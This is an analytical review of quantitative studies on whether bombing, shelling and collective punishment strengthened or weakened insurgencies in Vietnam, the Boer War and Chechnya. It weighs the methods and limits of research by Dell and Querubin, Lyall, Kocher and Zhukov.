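### A cutoff that planners did not design

Dell and Querubin used the Hamlet Evaluation System to find a better source of variation in bombing. The system's computer grouped most of the 169 questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it used the answers to estimate the probability that a hamlet belonged to each of five security classes, then converted those probabilities into a score from 1 to 5. (A 5, or an A, means very secure, so the scale runs opposite to the control rating that Kocher and colleagues use.) The computer then rounded each topic score to a whole number and combined the rounded scores into one overall grade.

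Because of the rounding, nearly identical hamlets could receive different grades. In a simplified version with only two topics, the computer would average the two rounded scores and round the result down. A hamlet that scored 4.7 and 4.49 would get a 5 and a 4, which average to 4.5 and become a B. A hamlet that scored 4.7 and 4.50 would get two 5s and become an A. Military planners saw only the letter grades.

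Planners allotting weekly air strikes considered the grade along with other factors, such as where friendly troops were. So a hamlet whose unrounded score fell just below a cutoff was more likely to be bombed than one just above it. The computer never printed or stored the unrounded scores, but Dell and Querubin reconstructed them with the original formulas, which they found in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington.

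They then compared hamlets on either side of the cutoffs. The sample has about 12,200 hamlets, each included once, the first time it came near a cutoff. In the next quarter, the share of months with strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cutoff than for those just above it. The average share was 28%. The gap persisted until the Americans withdrew. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further bombing more likely.

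This measure includes artillery as well as air strikes, because the questionnaire did not separate them. Dell and Querubin attribute the difference to aircraft because they find no sign that the grades affected where ground troops went. The air force's records of bombs dropped suggest the same pattern, but they are incomplete for these years and too noisy to use alone.

### What average bombing did

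Dell and Querubin express their results by comparing a hamlet with no strikes to one with the average amount, which was strikes in 26% of months until the withdrawal. The table gives their main estimates in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of average bombing | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
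| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

The number of guerrilla squads is the outcome that best shows whom civilians helped, because these squads were made up of part-time fighters from the village itself. Their number would not have risen if the Viet Cong had only sent regular units from elsewhere to bombed areas. Average bombing also raised the share of households working for the Viet Cong's political organisation by about 4 percentage points, although that estimate is less certain. The bombing seems to have led more people to join, or at least help, the Viet Cong.

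The Viet Cong's political organisation handled propaganda, recruitment and tax collection. After bombing, the Viet Cong were 23 percentage points more likely to extract money or goods from residents, while the South Vietnamese government was less likely to collect taxes. Together, these results amount to a change in who governed the village, but they do not show how residents felt, since villagers may have paid Viet Cong taxes out of fear.

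The ranges in the table are wide. For example, bombing may have raised the chance of a guerrilla squad by anywhere from 5 to 49 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the cutoffs predict bombing only moderately well. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is between 10 and 12 for most of these outcomes, barely above the common rule of thumb of 10. The 2023 re-analysis of political science papers found that standard tests often understate the uncertainty of instrumental estimates.

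Some of the central estimates also look too large to take literally. Access to primary school averaged 88%, so a 16-point reduction from bombing implies that access would have been 104% without it. The estimate applies only to hamlets whose bombing depended on the cutoff, and these may have started from a lower level. The direction of these effects still seems more reliable than their exact size.

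A researcher who tests dozens of questions will find some effects by luck, so it is reassuring that the effects of bombing go in the same direction across many outcomes. Dell and Querubin also reduce this risk by combining all the security questions into a single index that sorts hamlets into a high-security and a low-security group. Average bombing cut the probability that a hamlet was in the high-security group by 17 percentage points.

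They are more cautious about why bombing helped the Viet Cong. It may have caused resentment, or it may have ruined livelihoods, so that people had less to lose by joining. They favour resentment because the economic damage in the data is weaker and slower than the loss of security, but they do not rule out poverty. They do not test whether people joined the rebels for safety, which would also fit their results.

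### Testing the design

The cutoff design would fail if hamlets just below a cutoff already differed from those just above it. Dell and Querubin compared the two groups on several dozen characteristics from before the score, and nearly all were similar, including earlier bombing and Viet Cong attacks going back to 1964. One of the few exceptions was that hamlets just below a cutoff were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have food other than rice available in the quarter before the score. With so many comparisons, a few such differences are expected by chance.

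Field officers could hardly have moved a hamlet's score across a cutoff on purpose, because they didn't know the classified formula and nobody saw the unrounded scores.

A placebo test uses the system's pilot year, 1969, when the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to the planners. If hamlets just below the cutoffs were bombed more for some reason other than the grade, the gap should also appear with the 1969 scores, but the difference in later bombing is about 0.2 of a percentage point and in the opposite direction.

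The grade might also have influenced other things that affected the Viet Cong, such as troops or development aid. Dell and Querubin examined American and South Vietnamese ground operations, naval attacks, local militias and aid teams in the quarter after each score and found no jump at the cutoffs. Over the longer run, though, American and South Vietnamese troops operated more often near bombed hamlets, presumably because security had worsened there. The long-run effects in the table therefore include the effects of both the bombing and the ground fighting that followed it.

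#### Neighbouring hamlets

Dell and Querubin also looked for effects on other hamlets within 10 km and within the same Viet Cong administrative district. They found little effect, and any they did find tended to go in the same direction as in the bombed hamlet. Bombing did not visibly make neighbouring hamlets more obedient. South Vietnam was bombed so heavily that most people probably already knew what an air strike could do, so one more strike nearby may have taught them little. A first strike might have had more effect where air strikes were rare.

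#### Who moved away

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that bombing would drive people to the cities on a massive scale and so deprive a rural insurgency of the population it needed. Dell and Querubin find no statistically significant effect of bombing on the growth of hamlet populations, and conclude that it did not cause movement on the scale Huntington had in mind. A villager who had moved to Saigon said that some neighbours had left but come back because they could not make a living where they had gone.

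The estimates are too imprecise to rule out substantial flight. Average bombing lowered population growth by an estimated 1.6 points per quarter, but the 95% range runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 9. Some of any reduction would also be due to deaths, which the population counts cannot separate from departures. The claim that migration was limited therefore rests partly on historians' accounts.

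### Marines and soldiers on either side of a line

Dell and Querubin also ask whether a less destructive approach worked better. The United States had divided South Vietnam into four military regions. The Marine Corps commanded the northernmost until March 1970, and the Army commanded the region to its south.

The Army relied on large operations and heavy fire. Its commander in Vietnam, General William Westmoreland, summed up his strategy as "firepower". Some Marine units instead lived in villages alongside local militias and avoided heavy weapons, because these were likely to hurt the people the Marines were there to protect. Marines also built schools and roads and provided medical care.

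The military historian Austin Long studied districts where the Army took over from the Marines in 1967. The Army fired far more shells than the Marines had, even on days without enemy contact. Of its rounds, 88% were harassment and interdiction fire, which artillery crews aim at a general area without a specific target. The number of refugees grew five times as fast as it had under the Marines.

The boundary between the Marine and Army regions followed an old provincial border, so hamlets on either side should have been alike before the Americans came. Dell and Querubin compare 302 hamlets within 25 km of the line. On the Marine side, the Viet Cong were 56 percentage points less likely to have an armed presence and 48 points less likely to attack hamlets. Schooling and health care were also better. But the Viet Cong's political organisation was as active there as on the Army side. If the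 Marines did weaken the insurgents, they seem to have driven off the fighters but not the organisers.

Opinion surveys also suggest more support in the Marine region, where respondents were 16 points more likely to say that they liked Americans and 38 points more likely to call the American presence beneficial. They also had more confidence in the South Vietnamese government and police. This evidence is weaker than the comparison at the boundary. Only 13 surveyed hamlets were within 25 km of the line, so Dell and Querubin had to include places up to 100 km away, and hamlets that far apart can differ for many reasons. People may also have told interviewers what they thought the authorities wanted to hear.

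Several things limit the comparison even at the boundary:

- The Marines used less firepower, gave more aid and worked more closely with local forces, all at once. The data cannot show which of these mattered.
- The two services differed in other ways. Army officers normally spent six months of their year in combat posts, while Marine officers could spend the whole year there. Average scores on the armed forces' aptitude test, on the other hand, were about the same.
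- The two sides of the line were not perfectly alike beforehand. Maps from 1929 show more roads on the Marine side, and more military posts.
- The measures run up to April 1971, although the Army had taken command of the Marine region a year earlier.
- Both regions contained large American forces, so the comparison says nothing about how either approach would have fared against staying out altogether.

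In both the bombing estimates and the boundary comparison, heavier force was associated with a stronger Viet Cong military presence. But the boundary comparison covers only 64 villages, and because it compares whole approaches to the war, it cannot show how much of the difference came from indiscriminate violence.

### How far the evidence reaches

The two bombing studies are more persuasive together than either is alone. The 1969 study covers most of the country's hamlets, including several hundred under full insurgent control, but it cannot fully rule out that aircraft bombed hamlets the government was already losing. The cutoff study largely rules this out, but it covers only hamlets near a cutoff. It also gives some indirect support to the 1969 study's simpler methods, because ordinary regressions on the 1970 to 1972 data give results similar to the cutoff estimates. Dell and Querubin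 warn that this similarity may be luck, with two errors cancelling out.

The hamlets near a cutoff were not typical targets, because most were fairly secure. About 81% were near the line between A and B or between B and C, and only 3% were near the line between D and E, the least secure grades. The system also collected no information in places that the Viet Cong controlled outright. The estimates describe strikes that planners ordered because of a slightly lower grade, whereas planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade. The cutoff study therefore shows that bombing moderately safe places on thin information strengthened the Viet Cong there, but it does not measure the effect of a well-informed strike on a Viet Cong base.

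The main evidence on insurgent strongholds is the 1969 comparison, in which bombed hamlets were more likely to stay under full insurgent control. But hidden differences between bombed and unbombed hamlets are also likely to be largest in these strongholds.

Both studies compare outcomes under bombing with what would have happened without it, so their results are compatible with the government gaining ground. Between July and December 1969, the share of hamlets under moderate or full insurgent control fell from 29% to 24%. Even bombed hamlets moved toward government control on average. Kocher and colleagues attribute the government's gains to troops occupying hamlets instead of seeking big battles, and argue that bombing reduced those gains. They also say that more bombing would probably have hastened the communist victory. The data cannot establish this, because they include no period in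 which the United States bombed much more heavily, and the relationship might change at higher levels of violence.

The Viet Cong were also unusual in having a disciplined national organisation, support from North Vietnam and a reputation from the struggle against French rule. Villagers who wanted to leave the government's side could turn to them, and those who wanted the rebels gone had little influence over them. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Russian shelling in Chechnya may have had the opposite result partly because the insurgency there was more local.

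## Why collective punishment can reduce resistance, and what happened in Chechnya

Indiscriminate violence makes obeying no safer for a villager than resisting, and American bombing seems to have strengthened the insurgents in South Vietnam. Yet some armies that punished whole communities went on to win. Lyall finds it puzzling that armies have used such methods for two centuries if they always backfire. Armies can repeat their mistakes, so this long use proves little, but it is a good reason to ask how collective punishment might reduce resistance without rewarding anyone for obeying.

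Researchers have suggested three ways collective punishment might reduce resistance. It may empty the land that feeds the rebels, lead villagers to press the rebels to stop fighting, or convince people that the rebels cannot protect anyone.

### Emptying the land

An army that drives villagers out deprives the insurgents of food, money, recruits and cover. Lyall adds that rebels who pay recruits in loot run short of it, and that people who have lost their livelihoods may join the government's forces for the wages. These effects don't depend on anyone thinking better of the government. In Dinh Tuong, a province of South Vietnam, heavy shelling drove many villagers into government camps. A Viet Cong cadre said that people hated the Americans but were also afraid, and that the safe areas shrank "like a piece of meat drying in the sun". Dell and Querubin found no clear effect of bombing on hamlet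 populations nationally, so Dinh Tuong may have been unusual.

Violence can also make it dangerous for rebels to gather in large groups. The number of partisan bands rose around Liakhovo, the Russian village that German troops razed. The historian Alexander Hill, whose research Lyall cites, concluded that the partisans had split their existing bands because large ones had become too dangerous, which would mean the rise was not a backlash. Hill argued that German repression held down partisan attacks in the region until autumn 1943, when the war was visibly turning against Germany.

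The Second Anglo-Boer War of 1899 to 1902 is the best-known case of an army deliberately emptying the land. Britain was fighting the Boers, settlers of mainly Dutch descent in southern Africa, who had turned to guerrilla warfare. British commanders destroyed farms and interned civilians in camps. According to the history website Brewminate, over 100,000 people were interned, mostly women and children, and over 20,000 of them died. The Boers surrendered in May 1902. In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, Downes (2007) uses the war as a case study of how a government can defeat an insurgency through indiscriminate violence.

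The camps may have worked by cutting off the guerrillas' supplies, or by making them desperate to end the war. An article in Small Wars Journal describes the British measures as an attempt to sap the insurgents' will. A guerrilla whose children were dying in a camp had a reason to surrender even if he had plenty to eat. We cannot separate these two effects using the outcome of one war, or tell how the war would have ended without the camps.

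Whether the British campaign seems to have worked also depends on when it is judged. *A Historical Overview of Boer Guerrilla and British Counterinsurgency Operations* (2022) describes a surge in both guerrilla and British operations in 1901, after peace talks had failed. Attack counts from that year might have suggested that the campaign was failing, while the surrender a year later, taken alone, would suggest that it succeeded. Securing Europe, Fighting its Enemies, a European research project, traces the campaign's legacy as far as 1948, when the National Party won the election that led to apartheid. Too much happened in those 46 years for the link to be easy to test, but the surrender is weak evidence that the camps won the Boers over.

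### Villagers who press the rebels to stop

A villager who wants the rebels gone can do little alone. Kocher and colleagues write that people must either act together to defeat the rebels who dominate their community or have enough influence to persuade the rebels to change tactics.

Suppose that each villager runs a 10% risk from the army while rebels operate nearby, and that the risk would drop to 2% if the rebels left. If all the villagers confront the rebels together, the rebels leave, but the confrontation adds a 3% risk for each villager. Each villager's total risk therefore falls from 10% to 5%. A man who confronts the rebels alone does not make them leave, so he still faces the 10% risk from the army, and the rebels can direct all their anger at him.

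In general, a village is safer if it confronts the rebels when

h − s > c,

where *h* is each person's risk from the army while the rebels stay, *s* is the risk from the army once they have gone, and *c* is each person's risk from the confrontation. Strong rebels make *c* large. An army that goes on attacking villages after the rebels have left makes *s* as large as *h*, and then the village gains nothing from driving them out. Collective punishment can therefore work in this way only if villagers believe that the army will spare them once the rebels have gone.

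Lyall gives examples of villagers who acted together. In Sudan and occupied France, some petitioned the rebels to stop. In Algeria and nineteenth-century Chechnya, whole villages went over to the government side, often with neighbouring villages. Villagers in Kenya and Mozambique formed their own defence forces against the rebels.

Under such pressure, rebel leaders who keep attacking from the village may drive its people to the government. Holding back makes the rebels less effective, and their commanders in different villages may end up following different rules. Lyall expects weak groups to give way most often, especially if they have no foreign backing and depend on local people, or if they are trying to build ethnic or nationalist loyalty. Groups that live by looting have less reason to care what villagers want.

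### Showing that the rebels cannot protect anyone

If violence shows that the rebels cannot offer warnings and hiding places, joining them no longer makes anyone safer. People may also conclude that the rebels are going to lose. Lyall, citing David Stoll's 1993 study of Guatemala, writes that large-scale violence can make people want the war to end whatever the government has done to them.

According to Kocher and colleagues, Stoll argued that the Guatemalan army succeeded with brutal reprisals against entire peasant communities it suspected of helping the EGP, a communist guerrilla army. Villagers formed civil-defence groups, which Lyall interprets as both protection against the guerrillas and a signal of loyalty to the army. The groups gave communities a visible way to show compliance, which random shelling does not. But joining one is evidence of compliance, not of support, since a man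 who refused might have marked himself as a rebel.

Yet young people from La Estancia joined the guerrillas after the same army's killings there. Kocher and colleagues note that violence can push people both toward and away from rebels in the same war, either at once or in succession. Individual cases cannot show which effect was larger, and Lyall's comparison of many villages in Chechnya is better suited to doing so.

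### The shelling of Chechnya

Chechnya is a mostly Muslim republic in southern Russia. Its second recent war with Russia began in 1999, after Chechen-based insurgents invaded neighbouring Dagestan. By spring 2000 the rebels had abandoned open battle for ambushes and mines. They then had 70 to 80 groups of 10 to 25 fighters each, against nearly 80,000 Russian soldiers.

Lyall chose Chechnya because he thought it was one of the places where backlash was most likely. The war was exceptionally brutal, and Chechen custom puts strong pressure on people to avenge an injury quickly.

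Lyall studied the 147 settlements within range of the artillery at two Russian bases, Shali and Khankala. From human-rights reports, newspapers, Russian press releases and rebel websites, he identified 159 strikes on 73 of the settlements between June 2000 and December 2005, and none on the other 74. The strikes killed at least 265 people and wounded 368. He required at least two independent sources for each strike, and left out shells that fell in forests and fire in support of troops in battle.

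For each strike, he found a similar village that the Russians had not shelled, matching the two on eight fixed characteristics, including population, poverty, altitude, the presence of a Russian garrison and the rebel commander active in the area. He also matched them on the number of insurgent attacks and sweeps in the previous 90 days. In a sweep, soldiers surround a village and check residents' identities. For example, the Russians shelled Sharo-Argun on June 5, 2005, killing one person. Its match was Guni, which was similarly small, poor and high in the hills. There had been no attacks or sweeps in either village in the previous 90 days.

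In the shelled villages, the average number of insurgent attacks fell from 2.11 in the 90 days before a strike to 1.50 in the 90 days after. In the matched villages it fell from 2.15 to 2.05. The difference-in-differences is

(1.50 − 2.11) − (2.05 − 2.15) = −0.51,

or about half an attack per strike. That is 24% of the earlier average in the shelled villages. Over all 159 strikes it comes to about 81 fewer attacks, with a 95% range from 28 to 136. Since Lyall counted at least 336 attacks before the strikes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 8% to 40%.

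The estimate changed little when Lyall adjusted for remaining differences between the paired villages. The reduction was still clear when he excluded Groznyy, the capital, where both sides had symbolic reasons to fight.

### Was the fire random?

If Russian commanders chose which villages to shell based on something they knew about the rebels there, that factor, rather than the shelling, might explain the later fall in attacks. Lyall argues that commanders mostly did not choose villages this way.

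Guns at the Shali base carried out 71% of the strikes, firing harassment and interdiction rounds at random times and for varying durations so that fighters never knew when it was safe to move. Lyall attributes the remaining 29%, from Khankala, mainly to accidents and drunken crews. Prosecutors charged some soldiers with firing artillery while drunk, and a Russian commander complained that soldiers would drink, fire a few shells, claim combat pay and drink again.

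Lyall also looked for patterns in the strikes, which were spread evenly over the days of the week, from 19 on Mondays to 24 on Tuesdays and Fridays. They varied more from year to year, from 16 in 2002 to 36 in 2000, though Lyall calls that distribution nearly even too. None of the eight village characteristics predicted much better than chance which villages the Russians would shell. The shelled villages tended to be larger, poorer and at higher altitudes, but differences of that size could arise by chance among 147 settlements.

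These checks cannot show whether commanders acted on unrecorded information. Harassment fire may also be random in time but not in place. Its purpose is to hinder insurgents, so officers would presumably aim it where they expect insurgents to pass. A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva doubts that such fire is truly random, but claims only limited knowledge of American army practice.

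Matching on earlier attacks reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose one village normally suffers one attack a quarter and another normally suffers three. In a bad quarter the first village also suffers three, and the Russians shell it for that reason. Matching would pair it with the second village, which was not shelled, because their latest counts are equal. In the next quarter the first village returns to one attack and the second stays at three, so the shelling appears to have prevented two attacks even though it had no effect. This error disappears if the timing of the fire was unrelated to recent attacks, so the evidence on whether the timing was random is very important.

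Lyall finds the same result when he analyses either base alone, which is the best reply to these doubts. Drunken crews at Khankala are unlikely to have chosen villages where the rebels were about to weaken. But Khankala accounts for only about 46 strikes, and Lyall has direct evidence of drunkenness or accidents for only some of them.

Russian indiscriminate violence in the North Caucasus, the region that includes Chechnya, was more frequent in districts where the largest indigenous ethnic group made up more of the population. Siroky and Dzutsati (2015), in *The Empire Strikes Back*, counted incidents of shelling, air raids and armoured attacks in 200 districts there from 2000 to 2011. The expected number of incidents roughly doubled with each 25-percentage-point increase in that group's share. Each 5-point increase was associated with about 4 more incidents in densely forested districts,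 compared with 1.5 more in districts with little forest.

Siroky and Dzutsati think this is because the government had less information in such districts. A close-knit ethnic community can watch its members and punish informers, and trees hide fighters from satellites. Their data include air raids and other deliberate attacks, and cover a much larger area than the range of the guns at two bases, so the results do not directly contradict Lyall's claim.

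They do suggest that Lyall should have included forest cover among his village characteristics. A forested village that always has more attacks would not bias his estimate, since he compares changes in attacks. But if rebels attack less after the leaves fall only near forests, forested villages would have a different seasonal pattern from the villages they are matched with. If the Russians also shelled forested villages more often, some of the seasonal change could look like an effect of the shelling, though nobody has shown that this happened.

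### Did the attacks move, or come later?

Rebels might respond to shelling by attacking from a different village. To test this, Lyall compared villages within 5 km of each shelled village with villages within 5 km of the unshelled village it was matched to.

| Average insurgent attacks | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Their matches | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |
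| Neighbours of shelled villages | 1.55 | 1.43 | −0.12 |
| Neighbours of their matches | 1.72 | 1.62 | −0.10 |

Attacks fell by almost the same amount in both sets of neighbours. The rebels do not seem to have moved their attacks to neighbouring villages, and there is no sign that the shelling frightened those villages into giving up resistance. The test would miss attacks moved more than 5 km away, but Lyall thinks these were probably rare because the rebels mostly organised by village and seldom raided across districts.

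He also checked whether revenge came after the 90 days ended. Shelled villages were most likely to see their first new attack in the first two weeks, and the chance then declined. In his main model, shelling reduced the chance of a first attack at any given time by 30%. In a simpler test, the difference between shelled and unshelled villages was not statistically significant.

This test has a more basic weakness because it looks only at the first attack after a strike. If a village normally suffers two attacks every 90 days, the next one will probably come within weeks whether or not the Russians have shelled it. If relatives of the dead then organise a wave of attacks in the eighth month, the test will miss it. Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about the longer term or the outcome of the war.

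Souleimanov and Siroky (2016), in *Random or Retributive?*, accept that indiscriminate violence in Chechnya briefly reduced insurgent activity in the places it hit, but argue that revenge came later. Using ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages between 2001 and 2005, they distinguish random violence from retributive violence, which punishes a village for something rebels have done. They find that after random violence, insurgent activity rose in the same area at least six months later. After retributive violence, it rose in other areas at least nine months later, because the avengers did not want the Russians to punish their own villages again.

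Both patterns fit the idea that people respond to how the perpetrator chooses its targets. If the Russians punish a village for attacks nearby, its fighters can protect their families by attacking somewhere else. Random shelling gives them no such reason to move their attacks, because the village is no safer if they fight elsewhere. Retributive violence might keep one village quiet while the total number of attacks stays the same or rises.

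Both delays are longer than Lyall's 90 days, so both studies can be right. The net effect depends on how large the later wave was. Lyall estimates that each strike prevented about half an attack in the first 90 days. If each strike also led to one extra attack in the following year, the Russians would have been worse off. Ethnographic work can show that people took delayed revenge and explain why, but it is not well suited to counting how often they did. Lyall's objection to rebel testimony, that it misses the people who gave up, also applies to ethnographic work.

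Repeated shelling makes the later wave harder to measure. The 73 settlements were struck more than twice each on average, so revenge for one strike could fall in the 90 days before or after another. Revenge before the second strike would make that strike seem to reduce attacks, while revenge after it would make the strike seem to provoke them. A study of the long-term effect would have to count attacks for a year or more after each village's first strike, and over that long it becomes harder to assume that attacks would otherwise have changed in the same way in shelled and unshelled villages.

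### What a fall in attacks means

Even if the shelling did reduce attacks for three months, Chechen civilians did not necessarily move toward Russia. Lyall interprets the drop in attacks as a sign that the insurgency was less able or less determined to fight. He considers whether rebels instead had less need to attack civilians to force them into the war, but rejects this explanation because only 5% of attacks targeted civilians.

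Full rebel control of the shelled villages probably doesn't explain the fall in attacks either. By 2005 only 500 to 750 active fighters remained in Chechnya, down from perhaps 10,000 to 12,000 at the start of the war, and they could hardly have kept the Russian army out of many places. Moscow was also winning over rebels by other means, so the drop in their numbers is not evidence that shelling worked. Siroky and Dzutsati describe how Moscow gave power and money to Akhmad Kadyrov and his son Ramzan, who had fought against Russia in the previous war.

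Lyall suggests that shelling turned villagers against the rebels, who then had to hold back. That explanation conflicts with his evidence that the fire was random. If the guns fired regardless of what anyone in the village did, the shelling would continue even if the villagers drove the rebels out. In the formula above, *s* would equal *h*, and the village would gain nothing by confronting the rebels. More random fire makes the effect of shelling easier to measure, but it also gives villagers less reason to change their behaviour.

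The complaints Lyall quotes suggest that villagers did not see the shelling as punishment. If they had wrongly believed it was, they might still have pressed the rebels. After one strike, a village leader said the crews fired every time they got drunk. Residents also often petitioned the Russians to stop shelling, so they seem to have blamed the gunners. Lyall offers no comparable evidence of Chechens petitioning the rebels during this war.

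Several other explanations do not depend on villagers being able to earn safety:

- **The fire hindered movement.** That is the purpose of harassment fire. Fighters who expect shells at any hour may carry fewer mines and set fewer ambushes without having lost any support.
- **People saw that the rebels could not protect them.** Even random shells can show this, and a villager may then stop helping the rebels without beginning to help the Russians.
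- **There were fewer Russians to attack.** Patrols may have avoided an area that their own guns were shelling. Lyall matched villages on the number of sweeps before each strike, but not on where Russian troops went afterwards.
- **The avengers were not ready.** Attacks may have paused while people buried the dead and planned their revenge, as Souleimanov and Siroky's findings would suggest.

Casualty counts help only a little in choosing between these explanations. Attacks fell clearly after strikes that killed or wounded someone, which counts against immediate revenge. If fear were the main cause, one might expect attacks to fall further after deadlier strikes, but they did not. Lyall cautions that he has too few strikes to test this properly. He also says that a full test of his theory would need detailed records of who joined the insurgency, how quickly it recruited and where people moved,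 which nobody has for Chechnya.

Lyall calls shelling civilians morally abhorrent and a war crime, and he does not recommend it. He compares villages that were shelled with villages that were not. Because the Russian army did not try to win civilians over, he cannot say whether doing so would have reduced attacks more than shelling did.

### Chechnya compared with Vietnam

Kocher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement with Lyall, the outcome measured and the way the rebels were organised.

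The difference in measures can explain only part of the disagreement. The control rating that Kocher and colleagues use reflects Viet Cong activity near a hamlet, so it is fairly similar to a count of attacks. Dell and Querubin's estimates also suggest a backlash in attacks, though the evidence is weaker than for the presence of guerrilla squads. No one has checked whether shelled villages in Chechnya also moved toward government control.

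The organisation of the rebels seems a more promising explanation. The Chechen groups had a joint council, but it was divided by internal disputes and in practice left most decisions to village commanders. A commander who lives among the people his attacks endanger may listen to them. But a local Viet Cong leader who wanted to give in to his neighbours had to answer to party superiors. In terms of the formula, pressing the Viet Cong to leave was more dangerous and less likely to succeed than pressing the Chechen rebels.

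The threat to villagers was clearer in Vietnam than in Chechnya, which suggests that village pressure on the rebels was not the main reason for the difference between the two cases. American leaflets told Vietnamese villagers that supporting the Viet Cong would get their village bombed, while the Russian harassment fire seems to have come with no message. Vietnamese villagers may have understood the demand without being able to meet it. Chechen villagers may have had more influence over their rebels, but they had no reason to think that using it would stop the shelling. The Chechen rebels' lack of central control could still have helped the Russians in another way, since a small village group that loses its routes or hiding places has no larger organisation to make up the loss.

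The length of time studied does not explain the difference between the two main results, because both cover about three months. The effects in Vietnam lasted longer than that. In separate work, Matthew Kocher found that a village's history of bombing since 1965 strongly predicted insurgent control in mid-1971, even after accounting for an earlier measure of control. Nobody has published a similar long-term comparison of Chechen villages. If Souleimanov and Siroky are right about delayed revenge, such a comparison might show that the effects in the two wars were more similar.

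The type of weapon explains less than one might expect. The US Army also relied heavily on harassment fire in Vietnam, and it faced a stronger Viet Cong armed presence than the Marines did on the other side of the boundary between their regions. The two services differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of harassment fire, but it does not support the idea that such fire generally suppresses insurgents.

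The balance of forces was also very different from that in South Vietnam. Judging by figures for spring 2000, there were at most about 2,000 Chechen fighters in organised groups and at least 40 Russian soldiers for each of them. Such outnumbered rebels could offer little protection, so people who wanted safety had less reason to join them. In South Vietnam, the insurgents still controlled many hamlets in mid-1969 and were strong enough to shelter people who turned to them.

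Lyall expects his findings to apply beyond Chechnya. He notes that 75 of the 106 civil wars since 1945 were at least partly ethnic, as this one was, and that Chechnya's income was within the usual range for such wars. But the proposed mechanisms depend on whether rebels can protect people, whether villagers can influence the rebels, and whether obedience brings safety, not on ethnicity or income. The Chechen rebels were weaker and more locally organised than the Viet Cong, so comparing the two wars cannot show which difference mattered more.

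## How much force it takes, and how long submission lasts

Perhaps Russia used enough force in Chechnya to break a weak opponent, while the United States, despite its heavy bombing in Vietnam, did not use enough to break a strong one. The political scientist Zhukov (2022) argues more generally in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)* that resistance rises as a government becomes more violent, up to a threshold at which the rebels can no longer replace the people they lose. Past that point, he argues, resistance collapses, even if the government kills more innocent people than the rebels do.

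Scholars of protest had proposed an upside-down U like this since the late 1960s. Zhukov applies the idea to armed conflict and tests it with local counts of violence.

### Outbidding the rebels

In Zhukov's theory, two sides compete for the support of civilians who care most about staying alive. Each side tries to make helping the other more dangerous. The government usually knows less about who its opponents are, so it needs more violence to do the same damage.

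He explains this with bullets. Suppose that three of every four shots the rebels fire hit a government supporter, while only one of every four government shots hits a rebel supporter. If the rebels fire 40 shots in a month, they hit 30 government supporters. To hit 30 rebel supporters, the government has to fire

(40 × 3/4) ÷ 1/4 = 120 shots,

which is three times as many. The other 90 may hit people who were helping neither side. As Zhukov puts it, "Violence is a substitute for information."

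The threshold exists because each side has a limited capacity for violence. Suppose the rebels have the men and ammunition for at most 40 shots a month. While the government fires fewer than 120, the rebels can respond to each increase by firing more themselves. Above 120, they cannot increase their fire any further, and helping them becomes more dangerous than helping the government. Civilians then stop helping, and the rebels lose the recruits and supplies they need to keep fighting. A government that can fire only 100 shots, perhaps because its laws restrain it, never reaches this point and only provokes more attacks.

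Neither side knows the other's limit beforehand. A general who sees attacks rise after a crackdown cannot tell whether the threshold is close or far away. This uncertainty also makes the theory hard to prove wrong, because its defenders can say after any failed crackdown that the government did not go far enough.

Zhukov's theory seems to contradict the earlier result that purely indiscriminate violence, however severe, never makes complying safer than joining the rebels. The results differ because Zhukov assumes that government violence can mistakenly hit neutral people but never the government's own supporters. In the formula D = (1 − p) × b − (a + r), *a* is therefore zero for anyone who takes the government's side. If the rebels' protection halves the danger and the rebels can punish at most 5% of government supporters, taking the government's side becomes safer once the government would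 harm more than 10% of resisters without that protection.

An army may be able to spare supporters who live in a guarded town. But shells that land on a village hit supporters and rebels alike, so *a* rises together with *b*, and D stays negative at any scale of violence. Escalation therefore gives people a reason to change sides only if they are also assured that supporters will be spared. Without that assurance, extreme violence could still end a rebellion by killing or driving out the people who might have joined it.

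### Operations and attacks in Chechnya

Zhukov tests the theory with incident reports from Memorial, a Russian human-rights organisation. They cover 35,130 acts of government violence and 9,451 acts of rebel violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012. He counts both for each of 14 districts in each of 144 months, and estimates how many rebel attacks occur in the month after a given number of government operations.

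Because the Russians did not choose where to operate at random, Zhukov gives less weight to cases where the amount of government violence was expected given local conditions. He also adjusts for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected all of them at once.

He fits one model with a smooth curve that can bend once and another that allows a sudden break at whatever number of operations fits the data best.

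| Government operations in a month | Rebel attacks next month, curved model | Rebel attacks next month, break model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| 100 | 18 | 26 |
| 187 (the estimated threshold) | – | 297, then a drop to under 20 |
| 250 | Under 1 | Under 20 |

Both models show attacks rising and then falling, as the theory predicts. But the break model's prediction of 297 attacks at 187 operations cannot be right, because no district had more than 64 in any month. The model assumes that each extra operation multiplies attacks by the same factor, so attacks have to double about every 25 operations to rise from 26 at 100 operations to 297 at 187. Most of the drop it estimates at the threshold is therefore above the highest level of attacks observed.

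The models also disagree about where the turning point is. The curved model predicts 18 attacks at 100 operations and falls back below one at 250, so it must peak before 175. At 187 operations it therefore has attacks already falling, while the break model has them at their highest. The curved model fits slightly better when Zhukov divides Chechnya into districts, and the break model fits better when he divides it into grid squares.

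Few months were this violent. The average district had 17 government operations a month, and the estimated threshold is eleven times that. Zhukov acknowledges that most of his observations are at the low end, where more operations go with more attacks. The downward part of the curve depends on a small number of extreme months, and attacks may have fallen after some of them for unrelated reasons.

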